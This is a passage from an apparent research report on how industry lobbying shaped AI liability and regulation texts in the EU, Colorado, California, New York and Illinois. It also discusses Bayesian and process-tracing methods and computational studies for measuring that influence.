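Business won its biggest concession before the first draft. The European Commission had considered reversing the burden of proof and abolishing the defence for undiscoverable defects, which protects a manufacturer if nobody could have found the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. BEUC, the European consumer federation, asked the EU to abolish the defence (BEUC 2020) and shift the burden of proof (BEUC 2022). Industry called a reversal radical and harmful to innovation. The Commission rejected the reversal, partly because it "could hamper innovation". It also kept the defence, as most of those it consulted wanted.

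In the public consultation, 95% of consumer organisations, NGOs and members of the public thought that technically complex products made it hard for injured people to prove their case, compared with 38% of business and industry organisations. The Commission compromised by letting courts presume a defect in some complex cases. It also let them order companies to disclose evidence.

The table follows the three rules through the drafts, using the Commission's proposal, the Council of the EU's negotiating position, the three-way comparison in the Council's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), and the final text, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024).

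| Rule | Commission, September 2022 | Council, June 2023 | Parliament, October 2023 | Final text, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When a court presumes a defect in a complex case | The product contributed to the damage, and a defect is "likely" | A defect is "likely" | It is "possible" that the product contributed and that it is defective | A defect is "likely", and disclosure has not solved the problem |
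| Disclosure of evidence | Courts can order the defendant to disclose | The defendant has to disclose | Courts can order either side to disclose | Either side has to disclose, if the other meets certain conditions |
| Defence for undiscoverable defects | Available in every country | Countries can restrict it | Available in every country | Countries can restrict it |

The final text is somewhat better for injured people than the Commission's proposal on the burden of proof and the defence. The changes to disclosure are mixed, because the defendant's duty became firmer but the claimant gained a duty too. Parliament's version would have made the woman's case much easier, because if experts saw a one-in-five chance that the app was defective, a defect would be "possible" but probably not "likely".

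According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *The Council adopts its negotiating mandate for a new EU law*, the Council simplified the presumption to give consumers a fair chance of compensation in complex cases. Governments therefore moved the text towards consumers on this point, although BEUC and its German member, vzbv, still wanted a full reversal. In *Product liability*, vzbv argued that connected devices are a "black box" to their users.

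The table below compares other written demands with the final directive. The demands come from BEUC's 2020 paper, BusinessEurope's *Product liability and AI liability directives*, Insurance Europe's *Product liability*, and DIGITALEUROPE's joint industry letter *Product Liability Directive* (2023).

| Who asked | Demand | Final directive |
|---|---|---|
| BEUC | Extend the 10-year limit on claims to 20 years | Refused, except that people have 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear |
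| BusinessEurope | Add only software embedded in other products | Refused |
| BusinessEurope | Apply strict liability only to high-risk AI | Refused |
| Insurance Europe | Have a minimum financial threshold for claims | Refused |
| DIGITALEUROPE | Drop Parliament's "possible" | Granted |
| DIGITALEUROPE | Let defendants ask claimants for evidence | Granted |
| DIGITALEUROPE | Limit disclosure to what is "strictly necessary and proportionate" | Partly: "necessary and proportionate", as in every draft |

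Business lost the dispute over software, the issue that matters most for AI. The directive covers all software except free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity, so the woman could sue over an app she had simply downloaded.

The timing makes the two requests that the negotiators granted weak evidence of influence. Industry sent its letter on October 20, 2023, three days before a trilogue meeting. The Commission and the Council had both used "likely" long before then, so the negotiators may have chosen the word that two of the three institutions preferred. Parliament's text of October 18 already included disclosure by claimants. Industry may have asked members of Parliament for it earlier, but this letter came too late to explain it.

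A later statement shows why a researcher shouldn't code a law from press releases. In *Product Liability Directive*, the American business group AmCham EU noted that the Council's announcement of the deal said a court "may" ease the claimant's burden, and hoped this meant countries would have some discretion. The final article, however, says that a court "shall presume" the defect when the conditions are met.

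The defence for undiscoverable defects could matter a lot for AI, because a model may fail in ways that no known test would have revealed. The Commission wanted the defence to apply everywhere, so that manufacturers faced the same rules in each country. But the 1985 directive had let countries opt out, and the Council restored that option. Governments can keep existing exceptions or create new ones for specific kinds of product, if these are proportionate and serve the public interest. A government might therefore make developers of medical AI liable for failures that nobody could have foreseen. This gave BEUC part of what it wanted, but the governments that had already opted out had their own reason to protect their laws.

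### The withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive

The AI Liability Directive never reached a vote. According to *AI liability directive*, the European Parliament's timeline of the proposal, the institutions suspended discussions until they had adopted the AI Act. The Commission sent an updated version in July 2024. In its work programme of February 11, 2025, it announced plans to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". It published the formal notice that October.

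Insurers had asked for this outcome. Insurance Europe had objected in its *Key messages on European Commission’s proposal on the AI Liability Directive* that the test for disclosure was too vague and would increase litigation. On October 31, 2024, eight days after the date of the new Product Liability Directive, Insurance Europe (2024) called for the AI Liability Directive to be withdrawn. It argued that the new Product Liability Directive already covered AI and that the EU should wait to see its effects. In its updated position paper, it also said that withdrawal would fit the Commission's promise to reduce regulation.

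The insurers' request came more than three months before the announcement, so the timing is consistent with influence. But at least three other explanations fit as well:

- **Opposition in Parliament.** Kosma Złotowski, a Polish conservative who drafted the consumer protection committee's opinion, rejected the text. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* reports that he also wanted to see the effects of the Product Liability Directive first. In May 2025 his committee called the proposal premature and unnecessary.
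- **Pressure from the United States.** The announcement followed a summit in Paris at which Vice President JD Vance criticised EU regulation of AI. Tiemo Wölken, a centre-left member of Parliament, pointed out that Vance had met Commission President Ursula von der Leyen there.
- **The Commission's own plans.** It was already trying to simplify EU law. Corporate Europe Observatory called the directive an early casualty of this drive, but offered no evidence that lobbying on the directive itself had caused the withdrawal.

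The Commission's official reason for withdrawing the AI liability proposal does little to help choose between the competing explanations, because it is close to boilerplate. *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (EAPIL, 2025) reports that the Commission gave a similar reason for withdrawing a proposal on debt claims. *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals* (Kroet, 2025) reports that it used the same phrase for a patent regulation, although Parliament had already agreed its position on that regulation. Agreement on AI liability was far off, but nobody had yet tried very hard to reach it. Parliament's lead negotiator, Axel Voss, was still planning votes for early 2026, and Poland, which chaired the Council, wanted to continue.

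The Product Liability Directive doesn't fill the gap left by the withdrawal. It covers death, injury, property damage and data loss, but not discrimination. The Commission had considered including harm from biased recruitment software but decided that other laws were better suited to cover it. A job applicant whom such software unfairly rejects must therefore rely on national law, without the extra help with evidence that the AI Liability Directive offered. That directive might not have helped every applicant, because one of its recitals suggested that it did not cover harm from a human decision that an AI system had merely informed.

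### Colorado's duty of care

Colorado's 2024 act (SB 24-205) covered "high-risk" AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, housing or health care. Developers and the companies using their systems had to assess the systems' effects and take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, so applicants could not sue under it. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) notes that many people feared private lawsuits would follow anyway.

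Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. They failed to agree on revisions in 2025 and postponed the effective date to June 30, 2026. Polis set up a working group, which published a proposal in March 2026. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026), the legislature adopted the proposal "nearly verbatim". Polis signed the resulting bill, SB 26-189, on May 14.

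Colorado's new law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that companies still have duties on transparency, disclosure and record-keeping, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. These duties apply when automated tools "materially influence" an important decision, a phrase the attorney general has to clarify. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

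This imposes a clearly weaker duty than the 2024 text, but it is stronger than the rules companies faced in May 2026, because the earlier act never applied to anyone.

The near-verbatim match shows that the working group supplied the text, but not which of its members wanted the duty of care removed. Polis's influence on the rewrite as a whole is the best documented, since he had asked for changes from the start. The working group had already been meeting since October when the federal government added pressure. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that President Trump named the Colorado act in a December 2025 executive order against state AI laws, and that the federal government joined xAI's suit. Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) attributes the rewrite to both Polis and the federal government.

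### Bills to limit developers' liability

California dropped a new liability standard when it moved from SB 1047 to SB 53, but it left ordinary negligence law in place. Other US bills would remove claims that people can already bring.

In June 2025, US Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act. It would protect developers from lawsuits over errors when professionals such as doctors or lawyers use an AI system to serve their clients. In return, developers would have to publish information about how the system works and where it fails. If a doctor had used the insulin software on the woman's behalf, she would generally have to sue the doctor rather than the developer.

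An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would protect frontier developers from liability if their models caused the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or more than $1 billion in property damage (Fortune, 2026). This includes cases in which a model helped someone create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. To qualify, developers would have to meet conditions such as having a safety protocol. However, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*, a developer could skip this requirement if it does not "reasonably foresee any material difference" in risk from a model it has already evaluated.

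OpenAI backed the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez said that transparency laws should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". The bill would probably have protected Anthropic too, since it covers models that cost more than $100 million in computing. Anthropic's 2024 letter on SB 1047 had also favoured some liability for catastrophes. Because the two companies took opposite sides, a researcher who treated "industry" as one lobby would have to record both a win and a loss, whatever happened to the bill.

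The Illinois bill's thresholds are nearly the same as those in New York's original RAISE Act, which used them to decide which models a company could not release. Illinois would use them to decide which victims could not sue. A search for shared wording could easily group the two bills together despite this difference.

### Outcomes that leave no new draft

Researchers cannot compare a withdrawn proposal with a later version, because none exists. Leaving such proposals out can make business look less successful than it was. A study of adopted EU laws would include the Product Liability Directive, where business lost the argument over software, but omit the withdrawn AI Liability Directive, where insurers got everything they asked for. To avoid this bias, a researcher has to start with every Commission proposal and follow each one to its end.

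A postponement changes very little of a law's text. Colorado's 2025 delay changed the act's start date and left every duty the same, so it would barely show up in a count of edits. Yet the delay gave opponents time to replace the act before any company had to comply with it. The same problem arises with the EU's postponement of its high-risk rules. Coding the start date as a separate provision would help, as would recording how long each duty was in force, which was zero days for Colorado's duty of care.

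A proposal that nobody introduces leaves little public record. For example, an EU directive that fully reversed the burden of proof existed only as an option in the Commission's impact assessment. Such assessments list rejected options and the reasons for rejecting them, but officials write them to justify the choice they have made. US legislators don't have to publish anything comparable when they abandon an idea, so researchers depend on interviews, leaks and public records requests.

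The most useful evidence on withdrawals would be the Commission's internal papers from the weeks before the decision. Wölken asked for documents, got no answer and sued in July 2025, according to MLex's *EU lawmaker sues European Commission over AI liability, patents bills withdrawal* (2025). He had some reason for hope, because two months earlier the General Court had annulled the Commission's refusal to give a journalist von der Leyen's text messages with the head of Pfizer, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-36/23* (2025). But a court can't order the release of messages that nobody kept, and conversations at a summit may leave no record.

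National governments' files are another source. For example, Ireland's enterprise ministry holds a consultation paper in which BusinessEurope asked for strict liability to apply only to high-risk AI. Governments also submitted comments on the AI Liability Directive in October 2024. Comparing those comments with what lobbyists had sent each government could show whether the lack of agreement came from the governments themselves or from the companies that wrote to them.

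## When a match between a demand and a draft shows influence

In most of the AI cases, a group asked for a change and the text moved in that direction, but at least one explanation other than the group's influence also fits the record. The table compares nine changes, and its last column gives the strongest alternative explanation for each.

| Change | Public record | Match | Direction | Stated reason | Strongest rival |
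|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 2023: lighter duties for most general-purpose models | Closed talks, some leaked papers | Same aim as Mistral and Aleph Alpha | Weaker than Parliament's text | European competitiveness | Ministers already wanted lighter rules |
| EU code, December 2024: outside assessment of fewer risks | Public drafts, confidential comments | Providers' objection, as the drafters described it | Weaker | Too few evaluators | The shortage was real |
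| EU code, March 2025: discrimination becomes optional | Public drafts, leaked papers | Same request from Google and Microsoft | Weaker | The Act's definition of systemic risk | The Commission wanted a lighter code |
| SB 1047, August 2024: no Frontier Model Division | Letters and dated drafts | Anthropic's request, partly met | Weaker | Worries about bureaucracy | Other groups had the same worry |
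| SB 53, September 2025: thirteen changes | Letters, staff analyses, dated drafts | Nine moved towards the trade associations' letter | Mostly weaker | "To address opposition concerns" | The governor wanted them |
| RAISE Act, 2026: new text | Successive bills, few letters | Long passages identical to SB 53 | Mixed, but no release ban | The 2025 duties were not specific enough | Officials wanted the same rules as California |
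| Digital Omnibus, 2026: later start for high-risk duties | Consultation responses, governments' comments | Similar to what trade associations proposed | Weaker | Late standards | The standards really were late |
| Digital Omnibus, 2026: ban on sexual images made without consent | Governments' named comments | Same aim as Spain, different words | Stronger | An "urgent need" | Parliament wanted a ban too |
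| AI Liability Directive, 2025: withdrawal | No new draft, closed files | Exactly what insurers asked for | Proposal lost | "No foreseeable agreement" | Opposition in Parliament or US pressure |

SB 53 has the fullest record, but the governor's role in the bill is still unclear. More documents help only if they show how likely the change would have been if the group had not asked for it.

### Comparing two probabilities

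Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, recommend asking how probable the evidence would be under each explanation and dividing one probability by the other. For a match between a demand and a draft, this likelihood ratio is:

P(match, if the group had influence) / P(match, if the rival explanation is true)

A researcher multiplies the odds they gave the two explanations beforehand by this ratio to get the odds afterwards. If the ratio is 1, the odds don't change, however closely the texts agree.

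Fairfield and Charman insist that the rival explanation be specific, because "the group had no influence" could be true in many ways. In their example, police find suspect A's glove at a murder scene. The glove is strong evidence against A if the only other suspect is a stranger, but much weaker evidence if the other suspect is A's bitter ex-spouse, who could have planted it.

The same thing happens with lobbying. Suppose a trade body makes ten demands on an AI bill and the final text meets eight. All the probabilities that follow are invented. If the trade body had influence, each demand had an 80% chance of success. The rival explanation is that the bill's author already wanted a lighter law, which gave each demand a 70% chance without any lobbying. Every success then multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.7, and every failure by 0.2/0.3:

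(0.8/0.7)⁸ × (0.2/0.3)² ≈ 1.3

Winning eight demands out of ten is weak evidence of influence if the author may already have been sympathetic. A researcher who began by thinking influence and sympathy equally likely should now put the chance of influence at 56%, up from 50%. The evidence is much stronger if the alternative is an indifferent author who would have granted only 30% of the demands unprompted, because the likelihood ratio in favor of influence is then about 209.

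Even 1.3 is probably too high, because the calculation treats the demands as independent. An author who decides to soften a bill is likely to grant several related demands at once, so ten demands may provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones.

Now suppose one of the demands was a reporting deadline of 17 working days, and the bill adopts it. If the chance of that match was 30% with influence and 1% without, the ratio is 30, and the probability of influence on the deadline rises from 50% to 97%. This one match is stronger evidence than the whole scorecard, though it is little evidence of influence on the other seven successes. Anthropic's $10 million minimum for fine-tuned models, which SB 1047 adopted, is a real example. It is weaker evidence than 17 days would be because other people could easily have thought of a round number.

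In an appendix to *Explicit Bayesian Analysis in Qualitative Case Research*, Fairfield and Charman (2017) express such ratios in decibels, ten times the logarithm of the ratio. They assign 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000, to evidence that strongly favours one explanation. The 17-day deadline would score about 15, and the eight successes against a sympathetic author about 1. They admit that putting numbers on such evidence is partly arbitrary, but the numbers are still useful for finding where people disagree. Two people who disagree about SB 53, for instance, may differ mainly on how many of the thirteen changes Wiener would have made anyway.

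### Testing the rival explanations

A draft can match a demand because it copied an earlier law. New York's RAISE Act has exemptions that CalChamber and its allies had requested by letter in California. It also has the $500 million revenue threshold from California's SB 53, although the associations had objected to thresholds based on company size. If their letter had been the source, New York would probably have taken the exemptions and left out the threshold, whereas copying SB 53 explains both. Companies may have urged New York to adopt California's law as a package, but showing that would require evidence of a request made in New York.

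The three safety groups that sponsored SB 53 got much of what they wanted from Senator Wiener, but he already agreed with them and had introduced a stricter bill a year earlier. He would probably have written some kind of AI safety bill without them, so their success is weak evidence that they changed his aims, though they may well have affected the details.

Field experiments can test persuasion more directly, by comparing legislators whom lobbyists approach with legislators they don't. *The Limits of Lobbying* (2023) reports four such experiments, run with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. The experiments produced no evidence that lobbyists' expertise changed legislators' positions, which fits Hall and Deardorff's view that lobbyists mostly help allies. Lobbyists may still have influenced the wording of a clause, since the experiments measured only legislators' public positions.

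Lobbies can influence a draft without making a demand if the drafter anticipates their objections. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür 2008) gives the example of European farm policy, where the Commission probably considers how farm lobbies will react before it proposes a reform. The lobbies may then have little to ask for. SB 53 never contained SB 1047's liability standard, so no letter about SB 53 can have removed it. But the campaign against SB 1047 may have contributed to the veto, and the veto gave Wiener a reason to leave liability out of SB 53. If it did contribute, the companies' influence on SB 53 came a year before the draft.

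Large organisations may benefit from anticipation more than small ones. *Structural lobbying power?* (2026), a survey of interest group leaders in eight European countries and regions during the Covid-19 pandemic, found that larger organisations reported getting more of what they wanted even when they lobbied little. These are the leaders' own impressions, so they support the idea but don't measure how much policy changed.

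A draft may match a lobby group's demand because a governor or foreign government pressed for the same change. The most useful evidence therefore comes from points on which the government and the lobby group wanted different things. Governor Newsom's expert group had recommended third-party risk assessments, so following its report can't explain why SB 53 lost its audits. Newsom's office may have disagreed with the experts, or industry may have objected in private. The ban on local AI rules matched nothing in the July letter, which suggests that someone else wanted it or that industry asked for it separately.

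If a Commission document from January 2025 already included plans to withdraw the AI Liability Directive, the February summit with Vice President Vance could not have caused the withdrawal. Earlier American pressure or the insurers' request from the previous October still could have.

A better technical argument can change a draft. CalChamber's complaint about certifying untrained models led committee staff to remove an exemption from SB 1047, which made the bill stricter. The argument seems to have persuaded the staff, because pressure from CalChamber would more likely have produced a workable exemption.

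The drafters of the EU code eased the rules on outside assessment after providers said evaluators were scarce, then extended them in the next draft but delayed their start. A delay makes sense if the drafters were worried about the shortage, but it would do little for a company that wanted to avoid outside assessment altogether. An argument can still be influence, but only if the drafters would not have thought of it themselves, and experts in AI safety probably already knew that evaluators were scarce.

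Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl chose only demands that succeeded when they analyzed the Digital Omnibus. With hundreds of requests to choose from, a researcher can find a match for most changes whether or not anyone had influence. The probability of finding a match is then close to 1 in both cases, and so is the ratio of the two probabilities.

The choice of laws to study can also mislead. Dür warns that case studies tend to cover the most contentious decisions. SB 1047 and the AI Act attracted far more attention than most bills, so the companies' record on them may be a poor guide to what happens with bills that get little attention.

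### Process tracing

Process tracing, the step-by-step reconstruction of events that Wang used for the AI Act, depends on finding evidence that is likely under one explanation and unlikely under another. Collier's *Understanding Process Tracing* (2011) sorts this evidence into four tests, according to whether an explanation must pass the test to survive and whether passing is enough to confirm it.

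| Test | If the explanation passes | If it fails | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Slightly more plausible | Slightly less plausible | Most of the lobby meetings that members of the European Parliament recorded on the AI Act were with corporate interests |
| Hoop | Still possible | Ruled out | A request has to come before the change. Industry's October 2023 letter on product liability fails for disclosure by claimants, which Parliament's text already contained |
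| Smoking gun | Confirmed | Somewhat less plausible | The Wisconsin speaker's office asked for a bill "drafted as stated" in the Goldwater Institute's model |
| Doubly decisive | Confirmed, and its rivals ruled out | Ruled out | None of the AI cases has one. A complete internal record of who proposed each edit, and why the drafters accepted it, might qualify |

The strength of the evidence depends on exactly what the researcher claims. The Wisconsin email confirms where the bill's wording came from, but it is at most weak evidence that the institute changed the speaker's mind about campus speech.

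Collier says researchers should not apply the four categories of test rigidly. Fairfield and Charman would drop them, because evidence supports an explanation by degrees and a likelihood ratio can express any degree. The tests are easier to use than likelihood ratios, though, and the hoop test needs no numbers.

In their appendix, Fairfield and Charman apply the likelihood method to a 2005 tax reform in Chile. The right-wing opposition, which had long defended a tax break for wealthy shareholders, voted to abolish it. President Ricardo Lagos had publicly challenged the opposition's presidential candidate to do so during a campaign in which inequality was a major issue. Fairfield and Charman compare the theory that this challenge forced the vote with three other explanations: Chile's habit of cross-party compromise, ordinary competition for the average voter, and the shrinking value of the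 tax break to the rich.

Some of their evidence comes from earlier failures to pass the reform. The governing coalition had considered it several times in the 1990s and given up because the right resisted, and talks with business early in Lagos's term had failed too. A habit of compromise can't easily explain why the right gave way only in 2005. They also cite a right-wing deputy, who said the opposition had accepted the reform reluctantly "so as not to harm the presidential option". Politicians don't usually volunteer that they voted out of fear, so this is much better evidence than the same claim from Lagos's side would have been.

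For the AI Act, Wang also used congruence analysis, which compares each theory's predictions with what happened. The theory that Mistral and Aleph Alpha changed their governments' minds passes the hoop test on timing, but so does the theory that ministers already agreed with the companies. Meeting notes showing what ministers thought beforehand would help to tell the two theories apart.

Dür argues that counting successful demands tends to overestimate influence, while process tracing tends to underestimate it because researchers can miss influence that left no documents. Nobody has published a letter asking for the removal of SB 53's audits, for example, but a lobbyist could have asked for it in Wiener's office. Dür recommends using both methods on the same case.

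Two explanations can also both be true, as Collier points out in a 2019 addendum. Industry may have asked for the September changes to SB 53, and the governor may have insisted on them. Fairfield and Charman suggest treating each mixture as a separate explanation, such as "mostly industry", "both about equally" or "mostly the governor", and judging the evidence under each.

### Evidence that would strengthen the case

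Refused demands help to show what a bill's author would have done anyway. If an author refused a trade body's demands in one session and granted them in the next, the author's own views are a less convincing explanation, unless they had changed. It also helps to compare the trade body's success with that of other groups. In the invented example, suppose safety groups made ten demands on unrelated parts of the bill. If they also won eight, the author was probably granting most requests, but if they won only two, the author was favouring the trade body, perhaps because the author already agreed with it.

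A good measure of success has to take account of what would happen if no law passed. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, asked Commission officials to place each group's position on a scale from 0 to 100, along with the outcome and the result if the proposal failed. They calculated a group's success as:

*s* = |*x* − *R*| − |*x* − *O*|

Here *x* is the group's position, *R* is the result without a new law and *O* is the outcome. On limits for tyre noise, manufacturers wanted no change (0), which was also the result without a new law. Environmental groups wanted the strictest limit (100). The outcome was about 75, so the manufacturers scored −75 and the environmental groups scored 75.

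Measuring only the distance to the outcome can give the opposite answer. On the median issue, the outcome was at 50, business at 27 and citizen groups at 100. Business was closer to the outcome, but with no new law the result would have been 0, so the law moved the result 50 points closer to citizen groups' position and only 4 points closer to business's.

Across all the issues, 65% of citizen groups gained and 12% lost, while 39% of business groups gained and 44% lost. Dür and colleagues don't claim that this measures influence, though they argue that luck alone would not consistently favour one type of group. Random luck would not, but citizen groups were mostly on the side of the Commission, which writes the proposals, so they could gain on issue after issue without changing anything.

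Testimony is most useful when it goes against the speaker's interests. Dür notes that lobbyists may exaggerate their influence to impress their members, or play it down to avoid provoking opponents, while officials like to say that nobody influences them. In surveys on EU trade policy, campaign groups and business lobbyists each said the other had the influence. The independent experts who drafted the EU code wrote that they had eased a measure partly because of providers' objections. They had little to gain by saying this, so their statement needs much less support than a company's claim of success would.

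Natural experiments come closest to showing what would have happened otherwise. They rely on a change that neither the lobbyists nor the drafters caused. When a party loses many seats in Congress, for example, some of its remaining members have to leave their committees. In *Money in Exile*, Powell (2014) used these removals to show that business interests give money for short-term access to influential legislators. If donors were only supporting people who shared their views, the loss of a committee seat should have made little difference to their donations. This is good evidence that donors want access, but it doesn't show that they get it.

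A change of committee chair could provide a similar test for AI bills. In Congress, members' apparent influence rises significantly when they become chair, while ordinary committee seats usually have small effects, according to LegBranch's *The power of committee chairs*. A researcher could check whether a company's requests succeed less often after a chair it supported leaves, while the company and its demands stay the same. A new chair also has different opinions, so the researcher would need to compare the company with others that wanted similar things but had no ties to the old chair.

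The reason for a change of committee chair also matters. Fouirnaies and Hall (2016), in *How Do Interest Groups Seek Access to Committees?*, argue that interest groups should also value access to the people who assign committee seats. If a company helped to choose the new chair, the change is part of its lobbying. The test is fairer when the old chair leaves because of a term limit or an unexpected election defeat.

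### Influence outside the drafts

The California letters are mostly evidence about wording. They can show why a threshold or definition changed, but not why a bill left out a subject entirely. Dür points out that even a sample of all published Commission proposals misses those that lobbyists blocked before publication, so it understates influence. It would be better to start with a list of ideas that existed before the lobbying, such as the recommendations of Newsom's expert group, and record which ones reached a bill.

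Companies may also affect which ideas legislators take seriously. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six US Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. Most participants represented the technology industry, and the paper looks at how their accounts of AI made some kinds of regulation seem impossible or even un-American. A senator persuaded that licensing AI models was unworkable might never propose a licensing clause, which would leave no text to compare with anyone's demands. But the senators invited the witnesses, and some senators may already have held the same views. Comparing the senators' statements and draft bills from before and after the hearings would be a better test than the testimony alone.

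Other decisions come after the law passes, such as the EU's technical standards, the Colorado attorney general's clarification of "materially influence", and any reporting duties that New York's new office adds. A company that expects favorable decisions at this stage has less reason to contest the law's wording, so its demands on the drafts may understate what it wants. To assess its influence at this stage, a researcher would need the working drafts of the standard or guidance, the comments on them, and the drafters' names and employers.

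## How a computational study of AI drafts could be run

Most of the evidence on industry influence over AI rules comes from people comparing letters with drafts by hand, which limits how many demands they can check. Software could check far more, but as of early December 2026 nobody appears to have published a study that uses it to match lobby papers to successive drafts of an AI law. The existing studies mostly analyse what groups wrote in consultations, without tracing it into the drafts.

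### Studies of AI consultations

The closest existing study is a master's thesis, *What Survives Legalisation?* (Lake, 2026), which compares 326 position papers from the European Commission's 2020 consultation on AI with the AI Act adopted in 2024. Lake used search rules to sort sentences into themes such as innovation, fundamental rights and human oversight, then measured how closely each cluster of papers matched the Act's mix of themes. Claims about regulatory design and oversight were more visible in the law than broad values or strategic aims, which is not very surprising, since any law consists largely of duties and procedures. The study leaves out the drafts between the Commission's 2020 white paper and the final Act. Its themes also don't record which change a paper wanted, so a demand for more oversight can look the same as a demand for less. Lake doesn't present the resemblance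 between the papers and the Act as influence.

In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined the evidence that commenters gave to US federal agencies. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 potential AI regulations, many of which were only requests for information. After removing comments shorter than two pages, mass-campaign letters and supplementary files, they had 2,664 left. They then used a language model to identify the sources each comment cited. About 80% of the citations it returned were correct, and it found between 81% and 90% of the real ones, depending on their format.

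For comments of equal length, campaign groups, trade associations, universities and government bodies cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as companies. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as companies did. This counts against the idea that companies use public comments to overwhelm regulators with technical evidence, though they may supply it in meetings instead. Tran and colleagues could not test whether the evidence had any effect, because many of the proposals have not led to a regulation.

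Other projects use evidence less directly tied to the drafts. *Traceable by Design* (Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study that grouped 830 responses on the AI Act and two other EU digital laws by topic. *Lost in Translation* (2025) compared who answered government calls for comment on AI in three countries. In Australia, 36% of respondents were individuals and 24% were firms. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* reports 249 cases that fit patterns of industry capture, but the researchers took them from 100 news stories.

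### Repeatable but wrong

Language models can score thousands of documents with little effort and can give almost the same scores every time. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, tested whether such scores measure what researchers want them to. They used 857 submissions to the Commission's AI consultations from 2020 and 2021. For 348 of these, the submitter had also answered survey questions about how concerned they were about AI safety, rights and explainability.

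A language model read each submission five times and scored it from 0 to 5 on the same three subjects. The five runs agreed almost perfectly, with a reliability coefficient above 0.99. But the scores barely correlated with the survey answers, at 0.03 for safety, 0.10 for explainability and 0.18 for rights, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match.

Much of the gap probably arises because the model and the survey measured different things. The model classified whether a text discussed safety risks, while survey respondents reported how concerned they were. A trade association can write five pages about safety because the Commission asked about it, without being very worried. Relative to other respondents, business associations expressed more concern in their submissions than in the survey, while public authorities expressed less. The survey is also an imperfect measure of concern,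 since respondents knew that the Commission would read those answers too. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina tested only one model, and a better prompt might have improved the results.

The same mistake would be easy to make with drafts. A program that checks whether a letter discusses audits will give the same answer for a letter in favour of audits and one in favour of abolishing them. It will repeat that answer on every run, so running it again can't reveal the mistake. Someone has to compare the program's answers with a separate judgement of each letter's requests.

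### A template from environmental rules

The best model for a study of AI drafts is *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026), which analysed 70,075 comments on 36 rulemakings by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Fan and Yao split the rules into separate duties, matched comments to the duties they addressed, and checked what happened to each duty in the final rule.

Duties that five or more commenters addressed changed 69% of the time, compared with 51.5% for the rest. Within a single rulemaking, however, the difference was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the overall gap may only mean that contested rules change more. A study of AI laws should likewise compare demands within each law before pooling them across laws.

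Fan and Yao also found that duties with at least one opponent changed about as often as duties with at least one supporter. They recorded whether a duty changed but not in which direction, so this finding is weaker evidence about influence than it seems. If commenters opposed a reporting deadline as too short, the duty would count as changed whether the agency lengthened or shortened the deadline. A study of AI drafts would need to record the direction of each change and compare it with the request.

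### Collecting drafts and demands

The first step is to collect every public version of each law or code, with its date. Researchers should compare the texts themselves, even where an institution has marked the changes. The European Parliament's March 2026 report on the Digital Omnibus, for example, shows new text in bold italics but doesn't highlight "purely technical changes" by its drafting departments.

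The demands are more scattered. Useful sources include the Commission's consultation portal, Germany's lobby register, the letters excerpted in California committee analyses, and papers that groups post on their own websites. Corporate Europe Observatory obtained lobbying papers on the AI Act through freedom of information requests, and Tran and colleagues used such a request for 146 comments that an agency had not published. Governments make demands too, but their papers are sometimes available only to journalists. Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI* describes a working document, seen by the news agency, that contains 226 pages of member states' comments on the first compromise text of the Digital Omnibus.

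A program that reads only the text typed into a web form would miss many of the most detailed demands, because organisations often submit their comments as attached files. In the EPA data, 57% of comments consisted only of an attached file.

For each paper, the researchers should record its date, the draft it responds to and how it became public. Leaks and freedom of information releases tend to concern groups that journalists or campaigners already suspect, so a corpus built mainly from them would overrepresent demands from large technology companies.

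### Splitting the texts and linking the provisions

The next step is to split each draft into provisions. Fan and Yao searched for words such as "must" and "shall" and had OpenAI's GPT-5 check the results. On one rule, a second pass raised the number of duties found from 569 to 847, typically by picking up those in passive sentences or inside definitions.

AI laws need an even wider search, because some of their most important rules are not duties. SB 53's $500 million revenue floor is part of a definition, and the delay to the EU's high-risk rules is a change of date. A study should count definitions, thresholds, exemptions, penalties and start dates as provisions.

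The program then has to link each provision to its successor in the next draft. Article numbers are a poor guide because they can change between drafts. Parliament's duties for foundation models were in Article 28b of its version of the AI Act, while the adopted duties for general-purpose models are in Articles 53 and 55. When Fan and Yao required a duty to stay in the same numbered section, 61.8% of duties seemed to have changed substantially, compared with 27.4% without that requirement.

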